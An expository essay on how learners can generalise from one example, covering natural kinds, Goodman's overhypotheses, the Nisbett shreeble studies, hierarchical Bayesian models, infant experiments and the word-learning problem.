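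A ban on properties that mention a place would exclude "in Paris", but it would also exclude the reasonable inference that all kangaroos are native to Australia because all known ones are. Another repair would allow only terms for natural kinds, the divisions that exist in nature whether or not anyone draws them. Norton replies that "perfect cube" is surely as natural a term as any, yet no chemist who found a perfectly cubic crystal of table salt would expect every other salt crystal to be one. And if we define natural kinds as the classes that support induction, the repaired rule is circular.

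Bayes' rule does not supply the missing restriction either. Let *q* be the probability that a sample would show a certain crystal form if not all samples had it. One sample with that form then multiplies the odds that all samples have it by 1/*q*, and *n* independent samples with that form multiply them by 1/*q*ⁿ. With enough samples the odds become enormous, but Curie had very few. If the odds start even, one sample raises them to 2 to 1 when *q* is 1/2, and to 100 to 1 when *q* is 1/100. Norton objects that nobody has a basis for choosing such numbers, and that the same calculation could support the conclusion that all radium chloride is in Paris. A defender of Bayes' rule can answer that chemists had good reason to make *q* small for crystal form but no reason to do so for location. That answer is fair, but it concedes Norton's main point, because the inference then depends on what chemists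 knew about crystals.

### Why one crystal was enough

Crystals of a single salt can have many outlines. Table salt usually forms cubes, but it forms octahedra if urea is present, and crystals of many minerals grow lopsided. Crystallographers therefore sort crystals by their axes, and in Curie's time they recognised six systems. The cubic system, which includes both the cube and the regular octahedron, has three equal axes at right angles. The monoclinic system, which includes barium chloride, has three unequal axes, two of which meet at a slant while the third is perpendicular to both. A chemist can safely conclude from one crystal that all table salt belongs to the cubic system, although that crystal's outline is a poor guide to the outlines of others.

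Mineralogists took generations to find this way of describing crystals. Around 1800 the French mineralogist René Just Haüy proposed that every crystalline substance consists of tiny identical blocks, whose shape is fixed for that substance. If he had been right, mineralogists could have reasoned deductively from one crystal to all crystals of the same substance. The mineral heavy spar seemed to refute him, because its angles differed by three and a half degrees between samples from Sicily and Derbyshire. But one turned out to be barium sulphate and the other strontium sulphate. Mineralogists had mistaken two substances for one, and each had a single form, as Haüy's theory predicted.

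Other exceptions were genuine. Carbon occurs as both graphite and diamond, calcium carbonate as both calcite and aragonite, and titanium dioxide as three different minerals. Chemists call this polymorphism. Haüy's theory survived as the weaker principle that each crystalline substance *generally* has a single characteristic form. According to Norton, this fact justified Curie's inference. The inference is inductive because the principle has exceptions, and radium chloride might have been one of them.

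Norton maintains that "generally" means something different in each field. If we say that ten tosses of a coin will generally not all be heads, we expect an exception about once in 1,024 attempts. In crystallography, the word means "unless polymorphism interferes" and implies no particular failure rate. We therefore reduce the risk by learning more about polymorphism. Growing crystals at another temperature would be a better test than examining a hundred more from the same dish.

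Curie's wording reduced the risk further, because she claimed that radium chloride crystallises like barium chloride. Chemically similar salts usually form similar crystals, and radium is so similar to barium that separating them was the hardest part of her work. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have a matching one, in which case her claim would still be true.

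Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, gives a simpler pair of cases. A few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C are enough to establish the melting point of bismuth, but a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C do not establish the melting point of wax. This is because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. (Some elements, such as sulphur, are exceptions because they have several forms with different melting points.) Norton holds that facts like these make an induction good even if the person making it is unaware of them. Knowing that an induction is good is harder, because it requires knowing such facts, and chemists had to learn the facts about crystals and elements by induction from earlier samples.

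### What holds a kind together

Theories of kinds try to explain why there are so many facts of this sort. Mill observed that white things have nothing in common except their whiteness and whatever follows from it, while generations of research have not exhausted what samples of phosphorus have in common. He called classes like phosphorus Kinds. A Kind differs from other classes in that its members share "an indeterminate multitude of properties", none of which can be deduced from the others. Magnus (2014) explains in *John Stuart Mill on taxonomy and natural kinds* that we recognise phosphorus by a few marks, and because it is a Kind, we can count on other samples to share many further properties with the one in the laboratory. Mill thought it was a basic law that certain properties occur together, with no deeper cause.

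Gold is an awkward case for this view. Mill held that two classes are not distinct Kinds if all the differences between them follow from a few primary ones. Physicists now trace the chemical differences between gold and other elements to the number of protons in their atoms, which is 79 for gold. On a strict reading of Mill, gold would therefore not be a Kind, even though this discovery gave chemists a better reason to generalise from one sample.

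Mill's doctrine also doesn't answer his own question about the crows. Animal species are among his standard examples of Kinds, so on his view crows share inexhaustibly many properties. Yet he accepted that if we found a white bird like a crow in every other way, we should call it a white crow. If we know that a class is a Kind, we know that its members have a great deal in common, but not whether they share a colour.

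In 1887 Mill's critic M. H. Towry argued that nature contains neither a class of white things nor a class of horses. We make both by picking out respects in which things are alike, and classes differ only in degree. Magnus replies for Mill that we would then have no better reason to generalise about phosphorus than about a class consisting of phosphorus and sandwiches. In 1888 Christine Ladd Franklin and Fabian Franklin argued that Mill was nearly right, but that he was wrong to suppose that nothing explains why the members of a Kind are alike. Samples of sodium probably agree because general laws fix their properties, given what sodium consists of. Animals of one species agree because they have a common origin, which may show itself in an unlimited number of ways.

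A century later, the philosopher Richard Boyd developed a theory that makes causes part of the definition of a kind. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he argues that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which consist of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. No single property has to be present in every member. In a sexually reproducing species, for instance, interbreeding spreads genes through the population, which helps keep its members alike in anatomy, physiology and behaviour.

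Boyd uses a problem that John Locke faced in the seventeenth century to explain why causes matter for induction. Suppose that every observed sample of a substance has a certain power because of its inner structure. We have reason to expect the same power in other samples only if we have reason to think they share that structure. If people had drawn the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, we would have no such reason. Boyd therefore thinks that, to the extent that we want to use a class for induction or explanation, we must base its definition on how the world is. Biologists have to discover what counts as a gene, rather than settling it mostly by convention as people do for fish forks.

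Populations partway between an old species and a new one are hard cases for Boyd. He accepts that there may be no fact about which species they belong to, and he argues that a sharp line would mislead biologists, because new species could not evolve without such populations. An animal that clearly belongs to the old species is presumably a less reliable guide to these populations than to its own. Interbreeding also cannot explain resemblance in every species, since some whiptail lizards reproduce without mating and still resemble one another closely. Boyd offers it as the mechanism only for sexually reproducing species, so something else, such as recent common descent, must explain the lizards' resemblance.

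Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who doubted that property clusters or social groups should count as natural kinds. Hacking pointed out that people who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, which changes what is true of the class. Boyd answers that this is an ordinary causal influence, and that classes of people can still correspond to real causal structure. His answer is persuasive about whether such kinds exist, but it gives less support for generalising from one member of a social group, because the evidence may go out of date as soon as the group hears about it.

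Hilary Kornblith's book *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993) combined Boyd's theory with a claim about the human mind. Psychologists had criticised people for drawing confident conclusions from very small samples. Kornblith answered that this habit is fairly reliable in a world that contains kinds, as long as people apply it to the properties that kinds hold together. It goes wrong when people generalise from a few customers of one shop as they would from a few samples of an element.

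The philosopher Ruth Millikan used the word "substance" for anything that one can learn about on one encounter and deal with better on later ones, as long as this is no accident. The term covers an individual person, a stuff such as milk, and a kind such as mice. A baby who finds out today that milk is good to drink can use that knowledge tomorrow. Samples of a chemical element are alike wherever they come from because they have the same inner structure. The members of what Millikan called historical kinds are alike because they were copied from one another or from the same model. One of her examples is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. A mechanic who has taken one of these cars apart knows a good deal about the next, because the factory built both to the same design.

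Historical kinds become less uniform as copying errors occur or owners alter the copies. Someone who learns a folk song in one village has a good idea of how people sing it in the next village, but a much poorer idea of how people sang it two hundred years earlier. A single example is therefore more useful when fewer rounds of copying separate it from the case we want to know about. This isn't true of gold, so it would be a mistake to look for one explanation that covers both gold and historical kinds.

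Matthew Slater argued in 2015 that a theory of kinds should not require a mechanism that holds a kind's properties together. On his account, the properties form a stable cluster, so that finding some of them in a thing makes it likely that the thing has the others, and this would still be true if circumstances changed in the ways that matter to the relevant science. Electrons fit this account easily, because as far as physicists know, no mechanism holds their mass and charge together.

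It is hard to know how far the stability extends. Europeans could easily have mistaken whiteness for part of a stable cluster that includes all swans. A naturalist who knew that separate populations of birds often evolve different plumage would have hesitated to assume that swans on another continent were white too. Slater may well be right that kinds do not need mechanisms, but learners who know of one can better judge where a projection will fail.

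### Random samples and single cases

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in a 2011 essay that philosophers had confused two sorts of inference. The first rests on a random sample, whose size matters a great deal, and it works equally well whether or not the class is a kind. If half the people in a city intend to vote for the mayor, the typical error of an estimate from *n* random voters is 0.5/√*n*, which is 0.05 for a hundred voters and 0.005 for ten thousand. The voters need have nothing in common except an equal chance of being asked. The second sort of inference rests on a kind, so one well-chosen and carefully studied case can be enough, and nobody has to draw it at random.

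Curie's sample was unrepresentative by the standards of an opinion poll. Much of her material came from a single mine in Bohemia, and she did not try to represent the radium in the rest of the world. This did not matter for the crystals, because the location of the ore has no effect on how radium chloride crystallises. More samples would still have been useful, since an impurity or a mistake in the procedure can spoil any one of them. Mill saw no other reason to ask a chemist to repeat an experiment.

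Many fields need both methods for the same class. One dissection is enough to show that the human heart has four chambers, but a doctor who wants to know the usual blood pressure of forty-year-olds has to measure many of them. Godfrey-Smith's distinction explains Mill's puzzling examples, in which the chemist and the observer of crows seem to collect evidence in the same way but with very different success. The chemist relies on a kind, while the observer of crows has neither a random sample of the world's crows nor much reason to think that all crows must have the same colour.

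Kinds can help a little even when samples are random, since Thorn and Schurz found that naturalness is an advantage when samples are small. But they were asking how common a property is in a whole domain, not how much the members of a class have in common. We might learn accurately from a survey that one bird in a thousand is a swan without learning whether the colour of one swan is a good guide to the colour of the others.

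### Which properties go with which classes

Whether one example is enough depends on the property as well as the class. Gold is a kind, but you can't infer the shape of one nugget from the shape of another. Norton makes the same point about bismuth, whose samples have the same melting point but differ in shape and location. For one example to be enough, whatever makes something a member of the class must also settle, at least for the most part, whether it has the property.

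| Class | One member is a good guide to | One member is a poor guide to | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Melting point | Shape | The structure of the atoms fixes how strongly they bond, but rivers and jewellers shape the lumps |
| Table salt | Crystal system | Outline of the crystal | The arrangement of the atoms fixes the axes, but the outline also depends on how the crystal grew |
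| Mallards | Anatomy of the wing | Colour of the head | Both sexes grow the same bones, but only the drakes have green heads |
| 1969 Plymouth Valiants | Layout of the engine | Mileage | The factory used one design, but the owners drove different distances |

Pairings also explain why a tribe's obese members convince nobody that the whole tribe is obese, even though one member can be a good guide to the tribe's language. A visitor who hears one member speak an unfamiliar language to another has good evidence that most of the tribe speak it, because children learn the language of the people around them. Body weight depends much more on things that vary within a tribe, such as age, health and appetite. Similarly, one third son in a lecture audience is no evidence about the rest, because attending a lecture has nothing to do with how many older brothers a man has. One would be enough if the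 lecture were at a club for third sons.

Jade is a class with two different bases. Mineralogists discovered in the nineteenth century that the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. Jadeite is about a tenth denser, so the density of one piece is a poor guide to the density of jade in general, although an excellent guide to that of other pieces of the same mineral. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that jade is not a projectable kind, since all the pieces we have examined might happen to be jadeite. His conclusion is right for density but not for every property. Both minerals are very tough, and carvers prized them for it, which is part of why people gave them one name. Someone who finds that one piece is hard to break can therefore reasonably expect the same of other pieces.

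Even elements, the standard example of a uniform class, vary in some properties. All atoms of lead have 82 protons, but they differ in their number of neutrons. Chemists used to treat atomic weight as a fixed property of each element, which one pure sample would reveal. In 1914 they found that lead from uranium ores had an atomic weight of roughly 206.5, compared with 207.2 for ordinary lead. Uranium slowly turns into a light isotope of lead, so the atomic weight of a sample depends on the history of its ore. The two sorts of lead behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so one sample remained as good a guide to that behaviour as before. Isotopes can make a bigger difference in hydrogen. Water made with its heavy isotope freezes at nearly 4°C, so even a freezing point can depend on the mixture of isotopes.

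When members of a species come in several forms, we can sometimes make a good projection by narrowing the class. From one wingless worker ant, we can conclude that other workers of its species are wingless, but not that the whole species is, because young queens and males have wings. Narrowing the class does not help us predict the colour of a harlequin ladybird, which may be red with black spots or black with red spots, even within one sex. We could define a class of red harlequins, but we would have to know a ladybird's colour before we could tell whether it was a member. To predict the colour of the next harlequin, we need a large sample to estimate how common each form is. We can still project the number of legs from the first ladybird we catch.

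The word "kind" is therefore useful only as a guide to where good pairings are likely. A class whose members share a structure or an origin will usually have many properties that one member can reveal. It will also have some that vary from member to member, and a learner can tell which are which only by knowing what produces each property.

### Conclusions that allow exceptions

Even a good pairing usually has exceptions. A mallard may hatch with a deformed wing, and a substance that has always crystallised in one form may one day crystallise in another. Either would falsify a conclusion about *all* members of the class, so philosophers may have been using one sample to support the wrong sort of statement.

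Schiller has proposed that induction supports generics, not universal statements. A generic is a statement about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most", like "tigers have stripes". It can be true even though some tigers are white all over. On this view, Curie's few crystals supported the generic that radium chloride crystallises like barium chloride, and finding an occasional crystal of another form would not have refuted it. The proposal fits Boyd's theory, in which members of a kind may lack some of its properties, and it removes the need to explain how anyone could establish an exceptionless law from a speck of salt. It also makes better sense of the albino crows that posed a problem for Godfrey-Smith's account of the emeroses, since "crows are black" is true despite them.

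Generics, however, are much less informative about the next case. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although no drake lays them, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although the great majority of mosquitoes do not. Good evidence for a generic may therefore give little reason to expect the property in the next member of the kind. The chemist expects much more. A manufacturer who orders a ton of a new alloy on the strength of one test wants to know that this particular ton will conduct electricity, and a generic about the alloy could be true even if this ton did not.

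## How can a learner know that a class is uniform before examining it?

A chemist with the first piece of a new metal cannot compare it with another piece to see whether they are alike. But the chemist has handled copper, iron and zinc, and every sample of each conducted electricity. Goodman used bags of marbles to explain how such experience helps. Suppose we empty several bags from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. We then draw one red marble from a new bag. We can reasonably expect the whole bag to be red, even though none of the earlier bags held a red marble.

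Goodman called "every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour" an overhypothesis of "all the marbles in this bag are red". In his terms, one predicate is a parent of another if it applies to the class of things the other describes. A generalisation is an overhypothesis of another if its class term is a parent of the other's class term and its property term is a parent of the other's property term. Here, "bagful in the stack" applies to the class of marbles in this bag, and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things.

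The bags we emptied support the overhypothesis that every bag holds marbles of one colour. Given that overhypothesis and a red marble from this bag, we can deduce that all the marbles in this bag are red. The emptied bags are not instances of that conclusion, and they would have helped "all the marbles in this bag are blue" just as much if we had drawn a blue marble. The induction took place earlier and covered many bags, so a conclusion drawn from a single instance, which puzzled Mill, can rest on a good deal of evidence.

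Goodman also saw that some generalisations fit the definition of an overhypothesis without giving any real support. He imagined the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bag of marbles. Many fleets are uniform in colour, so "every bagleet is uniform in colour" has many instances and counts as an overhypothesis about the marbles in that bag. Yet the colour of warships is no evidence about the colour of marbles. Goodman therefore required an overhypothesis to be projectable itself. "Bagleet" has no history of projection, so if the other bags in the stack held mixed colours, the generalisation that the stack's bags are mixed would override the one about bagleets.

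### Floridium, shreebles and the Barratos

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) quoted Mill's question and proposed that much of the answer is people's beliefs about how variable a class is. They tested this on 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had taken no statistics course in college.

The students imagined exploring a little-known island in the Pacific. They read about a new bird, the shreeble, that was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree. They also read about a man of the Barratos tribe who was obese and had brown skin, and about a rare element called floridium that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each property, they estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or samples of floridium on the island would have it, and explained their estimate.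 Some students read about one case of each, while others read about 3 or 20 cases that all had the same properties.

Students who read about a single case most often estimated 100% for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos. Estimates based on 20 shreebles or 20 obese Barratos were less extreme. The number of cases clearly affected estimates only for obesity. It may have had a smaller effect for the colour of shreebles, but that result was not statistically significant.

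The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the student had said the class was uniform or varied in that property. The averages in this table combine all three sample sizes.

| Property | Students who cited uniformity | Their average estimate | Students who cited variation | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
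| Barratos are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

Most of the other students either said that the sample resembled the class or repeated their estimate in other words. Some of those who cited variation mentioned differences between males and females, or said that where a bird nests can be a matter of chance. Ten students said that a sample was too small, and nine of them were referring to shreebles or obesity.

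A second experiment gives better evidence that beliefs about uniformity produced the estimates, because the researchers tried to change those beliefs. The table alone does not show this, since people sometimes make up reasons for a guess after they have made it. The researchers showed 115 Michigan students videos of a young man making choices, such as whether to listen to classical or rock music, and asked how many of 100 participants had chosen the same. Some students believed he attended Michigan, and others believed he attended Ohio State. Before watching, half of the students listed the most common subjects of study, ethnic backgrounds and religions at his university, which was meant to remind them how much its students had in common. The students who made these lists generalised more from the one man they saw.

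A learner's belief that a class is uniform can be wrong. In a 1980 study by George Quattrone and Edward Jones, students at Princeton and Rutgers generalised more readily from one student at the other university than from one at their own. They presumably knew how varied their own university was and had less reason to notice variety at the other. So a person may be confident about a whole group after meeting one member because they have met few of the others.

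### A model with several levels

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could get an overhypothesis from data by using Bayes' rule. They use the word more broadly than Goodman, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. Their model is hierarchical, meaning that it has several levels and each supplies the prior for the level below. For bags of marbles, it works like this:

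- The data are the marbles drawn from each bag, such as four black and one white.
- Level 1 is the colour mix of each bag. A bag might be 60% black, for example, and the learner has to estimate this from the draws.
- Level 2 describes the whole stack with two numbers. Beta (β) is the average colour mix across all the bags. Alpha (α) describes the variability within bags. If alpha is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour, while if it is large, every bag has almost the same mix as the stack as a whole.
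- Level 3 is a prior over alpha and beta, which the researchers set in advance. It treats all values of beta as equally likely and gives smaller values of alpha somewhat more probability than larger ones.

Suppose that we know alpha and beta and have drawn *n* marbles from a new bag, all red. How likely is the next one to be red? Let θ be the proportion of red marbles in this bag, and β the proportion in the whole stack. Before any draws, the model spreads its belief over the possible values of θ along a curve whose height is proportional to

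θ^(αβ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(α(1 − β) − 1)

The likelihood of drawing a red marble is θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve by θ for each red marble. After *n* of them, the exponent of θ is *n* + αβ − 1 and the other exponent has not changed. The average value of θ under a curve with exponents *a* − 1 and *b* − 1 is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is *n* + αβ and *b* is α(1 − β), which add up to *n* + α. Therefore:

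P(next marble is red, after *n* red marbles) = (*n* + αβ) ÷ (*n* + α)

It is as if the learner had already drawn α imaginary marbles from the bag, a proportion β of which were red. If α is 0.1, the first real marble counts ten times as much as all the imaginary ones together, while if α is 10, ten real marbles count as much as the imaginary ones. Laplace's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is the special case in which α is 2 and β is 1/2. His odds of 2 to 1 after one observation are therefore right for a learner who expects a certain amount of variation within each bag, but there's no reason to use them for every subject.

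| Marbles drawn, all red | α = 0.1, β = 0.5 | α = 2, β = 0.5 (Laplace) | α = 10, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

One draw in the first of these stacks is about as strong a guide to the next marble's colour as twenty draws in Laplace's. In the stack where α is 10, even twenty red marbles in a row leave a one in four chance that the next will be another colour. Nisbett's students treated floridium roughly like the first stack and obesity roughly like the stack where α is 10.

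### The next marble and all the marbles

A probability of 0.95 that the next marble is red supports a conclusion about the whole bag much less than it may seem to. To find the probability that the next 1,000 marbles will all be red, we multiply the formula's results for every *n* from 1 to 1,000. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this comes to about 0.69. For the next million marbles it is about 0.49, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number grows. The probability falls because the curve spreads belief over a continuous range of mixes and gives zero probability to a mix of exactly 100% red. It allows bags that are 99.99% red, and anyone who draws enough marbles from such a bag will eventually find an exception.

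A learner who wants to conclude that *all* the marbles are red must therefore start by giving exact uniformity some probability. Suppose we give equal probability to two hypotheses, that every bag in the stack has exactly one colour and that the bags vary slightly, with α = 0.1. Drawing one red marble from the new bag does not change these odds, because a red marble is equally likely under both hypotheses, though we do learn which colour to expect if the bag is uniform.

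Earlier bags can provide evidence that the next one is uniform. Each bag from which we draw twenty matching marbles multiplies the odds in favour of exact uniformity by about 1.19, and twenty such bags raise them to about 31 to 1, a probability of 0.97. A single draw from the next bag can then support a conclusion about every marble in it, but only for someone who took exact uniformity seriously beforehand. Taking it seriously would be sensible for the number of protons in atoms of a new element, but much less so for the skin colour of a tribe.

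### Learning how much a class varies

To test whether their model could learn the difference between skin colour and obesity, Kemp and colleagues replaced the bags with tribes. They gave the model invented data on 20 members of each of 20 tribes. In half of the tribes everyone was brown, and in the other half everyone was white. Obesity varied within every tribe, with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in five tribes each.

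The model inferred a small alpha for skin colour. After it observed one brown member of a new tribe, its average estimate was that 99% of the tribe was brown, and observing twenty members would have changed that estimate little. For obesity it inferred a large alpha and a beta of about 0.25, so it estimated that most of the tribe was obese only after observing many obese members.

The researchers compared this with a simpler model with fixed α and β. After one member of a new tribe, the simpler model estimated 75% for both skin colour and obesity. The formula gives the same figure if α is 1 and β is 0.5, their average values under the researchers' prior. The simpler model had the same data on 20 tribes, but those data could not affect its estimates for a new tribe.

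The simulation shows that experience of this sort would be enough to produce the pattern in Nisbett's results. But the researchers designed the tribes to make the contrast clear, so his students may have learned in another way. Few of them would have examined twenty elements, for instance, so they probably learned from a teacher that samples of an element are alike.

The model also suggests that chemists could have got the probabilities in Curie's case from past observations of salts, although Norton thought nobody had a basis for choosing them. Crystals of the same salt had usually belonged to one crystal system, while samples of it had turned up in many places. A learner with these data would infer a small alpha for crystal system and a large one for location, without a theory of what crystals are made of.

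How much a learner finds out about uniformity depends on how the examples are spread over the classes. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles from uniform bags, half of them black and half white, and varied the number of bags. The model's confidence that bags in general are uniform was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. Comparing α = 0.1 with α = 1, while keeping β at 0.5, shows why. Two marbles from the same bag match with a probability of 0.95 if α = 0.1 and 0.75 if α = 1, so 32 matching pairs favour α = 0.1 by more than 2,000 to 1. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the odds are only about 17 to 1. Single marbles from 64 bags favour neither value, because there is no second marble from the same bag to compare each one with.

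Knowledge about classes in general can come before knowledge about any one of them. In another simulation, the model received two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It then assigned a fairly high probability to bags in this stack holding mixed colours, though its estimates for each particular bag were still uncertain. The online tutorial *Hierarchical models* calls this the "blessing of abstraction". It suggests that a child who has seen one or two dogs of many breeds may have a good idea of what dogs are like but know very little about any one breed.

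The same tutorial describes what a child might learn from animals. Nearly all members of a species have the same number of legs and make the same kind of sound, so one spider is enough to show how many legs spiders have. Colour varies little within some species, such as elephants, but a lot within others, such as cats. A learner who used one alpha for the colour of all animals would get an intermediate value, and would be about as cautious as the students were about blue shreebles.

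Kemp and colleagues extended the model to handle such differences by sorting classes into groups, each with its own alpha and beta. The model inferred the number of groups, starting from a prior that favours few. In one test, it was given two examples from each of four classes. It separated the solid objects, which were alike in shape within each class, from the non-solid substances, which were alike in material. When it was then given one new solid object, it predicted that others of the same class would share its shape. It could do this because solidity was one of the features in its data. It could not have placed a new class if nothing about the example indicated the right group.

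A learner also needs to handle values it has never seen. After seeing only black bags and white bags, we might believe that every bag has one colour, or that every bag is either all black or all white. Both beliefs fit the bags we have emptied, but only the first lets us predict that if we draw a green marble from a new bag, the rest will be green too. The researchers let their model generalise to new values by including more possible shapes, colours and textures than appeared in its training examples. This assumes that the learner can already recognise a new colour as a colour.

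### Infants and boxes

In *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, Dewar and Xu (2010) looked for overhypotheses in nine-month-old infants. In their first experiment, an experimenter closed her eyes and took four objects from each of three boxes. The objects from each box had the same shape but different colours, for example four spheres from one box and four cubes from another. She then took an object with a new shape, such as a red star, from a fourth box. The second object from that box was either another star or an object of a different shape, such as a sphere.

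Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The infants in this experiment looked for 14.3 seconds on average when the two shapes differed, compared with 11.3 seconds when they matched. To test whether infants just like looking at two different shapes, the researchers showed other infants the same final displays, except that the odd object came from the first box, which had already produced objects of that shape. These infants looked about equally long at both displays.

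A second experiment swapped the roles of shape and colour, so that each box produced objects of one colour and several shapes. The results were similar. The averages were 11.4 seconds for different colours and 8.7 for matching ones, and there was again no reliable difference when the odd object came from the first box.

A third experiment tested whether infants would expect two objects from one box to match even without seeing what was in the other three, by showing them objects from the fourth box only. With shapes, infants tended to look longer at the matching pair, and this pattern differed reliably from the first experiment. With colours, they looked about equally long at both pairs, but the difference from the second experiment was not statistically significant. The evidence that infants learned from the other three boxes is therefore stronger for shape than for colour. Each half of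 the third experiment also had only twelve infants.

These experiments measured what infants expected of the next object. An infant could be surprised when a sphere followed the star without expecting anything about the box as a whole, just as the model can assign a probability of 0.95 to the next marble matching and a much lower probability to the next million all matching.

It is still unclear when children can use overhypotheses to make choices. *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys* (Felsche, Seed and colleagues, 2022) compared the choices of preschool children and monkeys with the predictions of models that could and could not learn overhypotheses. The children's choices were consistent with an ability to learn them. The monkeys performed at chance, which could mean that they lacked the ability or that they did not understand the task. *How can I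 find what I want?* (Felsche, Völter and colleagues) points out that studies of looking time suggest abstract concepts emerge in infancy, while other tasks often fail to detect them until late in the preschool years. This may be because looking longer at a surprising object demands less of a child than acting on the same expectation.

### Where does the top level come from?

If we need an overhypothesis to learn about a new bag, we presumably need something further to learn the overhypothesis. We could learn about stacks from a warehouse full of stacks, and about warehouses from other warehouses, but this cannot go on forever. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Learning Overhypotheses*, put the problem as a common question about Bayesian models: "where do the priors come from?" A learner cannot escape the problem by having no constraints at all, because no learning method does better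 than random guessing on average over all conceivable situations. This is the No Free Lunch theorem, which Kemp (2008) cites in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*.

Kemp and colleagues accept that something must be innate, but argue that it need only be the most abstract level of knowledge. They say modellers should keep adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. In the marble model, the top level contains nothing about skin colour, obesity or any other particular feature. They also found that changing the average of the prior on alpha made little difference to the general pattern of the model's predictions.

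They add that a model without the middle level could make all the same predictions if given the right prior over the contents of every bag at once. But that prior would be extremely complicated, because the learner's expectations about one bag would have to depend on what it had found in all the others. The middle level produces the same dependence from two simple priors. This is a good reason to think a learner could start out knowing much less than it ends up knowing.

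The reply also affects the old dispute between empiricists, who think very few constraints are innate, and nativists, who think people are born with strong constraints for particular subjects. Nativists often cite abstract knowledge that appears very early in life. But if abstract knowledge can come before specific knowledge, its early appearance is weaker evidence that it is innate. Dewar and Xu's results do not settle the dispute. The infants seem to have learned about the boxes during the experiment, but they may have been born with the ability to do so, or developed it over nine months of handling toys and food.

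The researchers built the features into the model as well as the top level, and a learner with different features would learn different overhypotheses from the same marbles. If the same draws were described as "grue" and "bleen", and all took place before *t*, every bag that was uniform in colour would also be uniformly grue or uniformly bleen. The model would then assign just as high a probability to bags being uniform in this way. After one green marble from a new bag, it would predict that marbles from that bag first examined after *t* will be blue. Adding another level would not help, because the higher levels use the same descriptions. The reply therefore explains how a learner can begin with fairly weak expectations about variability, but it does not answer Goodman's question about the choice of predicates.

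The researchers also told the model which bag each marble came from, whereas nobody tells a child which class a new word names.

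## How does a learner tell which class an example stands for?

A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" cannot yet use an overhypothesis about how alike dogs are, because "fep" might not mean "dog". The Dalmatian also belongs to the classes of Dalmatians, mammals and animals, and to many stranger ones.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of the language says "gavagai". The linguist would probably write down "rabbit", but the word could instead refer to undetached parts of a rabbit or a short stage of a rabbit's life, because these are present wherever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it. Quine concluded that there may be no fact about which translation is correct. Psychologists still use "gavagai" to name the more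 practical problem of how children settle on ordinary meanings, as in *A distributional perspective on the gavagai problem in early word learning* (Aslin and Wang, 2021).

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, illustrated the problem with the example of a Dalmatian called Max. A new word for Max might mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, Max alone, spotted things, running things, the front half of a dog, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. It might also have a meaning similar to grue, covering dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later.

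The psychologist Ellen Markman argued in the 1980s that children narrow the choice by assuming that a noun names whole objects of the same sort. She and Jean Hutchinson taught three-year-olds a new word for a German shepherd, and the children preferred to extend it to a poodle rather than a bone. These assumptions rule out the front half of a dog and the Lone Ranger's horse. They don't help a child choose between Dalmatians, dogs and animals, because all three are classes of whole objects of the same sort.

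### Why ruling out meanings is not enough

Most people who see one Dalmatian called a fep will guess that feps are dogs. If they see three Dalmatians called feps, and no other dogs, they will start to think that feps are Dalmatians. The second and third Dalmatians show that "fep" is not the first dog's name, but they rule out almost nothing else, because they are also dogs and animals. So a learner who only eliminates meanings that conflict with the examples would have no reason to switch from "dog" to "Dalmatian".

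We could give this learner an extra rule for choosing among the remaining meanings. One such rule is to prefer the basic level, a term Eleanor Rosch and colleagues introduced in the 1970s for middle-sized classes such as dogs, whose members resemble one another and differ clearly from members of neighbouring classes. They found that adults almost always use basic-level words when naming things spontaneously, saying "dog" more readily than "Dalmatian" or "animal". This rule explains the guess after one Dalmatian, but it gives the same answer after three. Another rule, which linguists call the subset principle, is to choose the smallest class that contains all the examples. It gives the right answer after three Dalmatians, but it would also have given "Dalmatians" after the first.

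We could also use one rule for single examples and the other for sets of three, but that would still not explain how confidence grows. If the first four feps were a Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound, we would be surer that feps are dogs than we were after one Dalmatian. If a rule had already excluded every other meaning, we could not become any surer.

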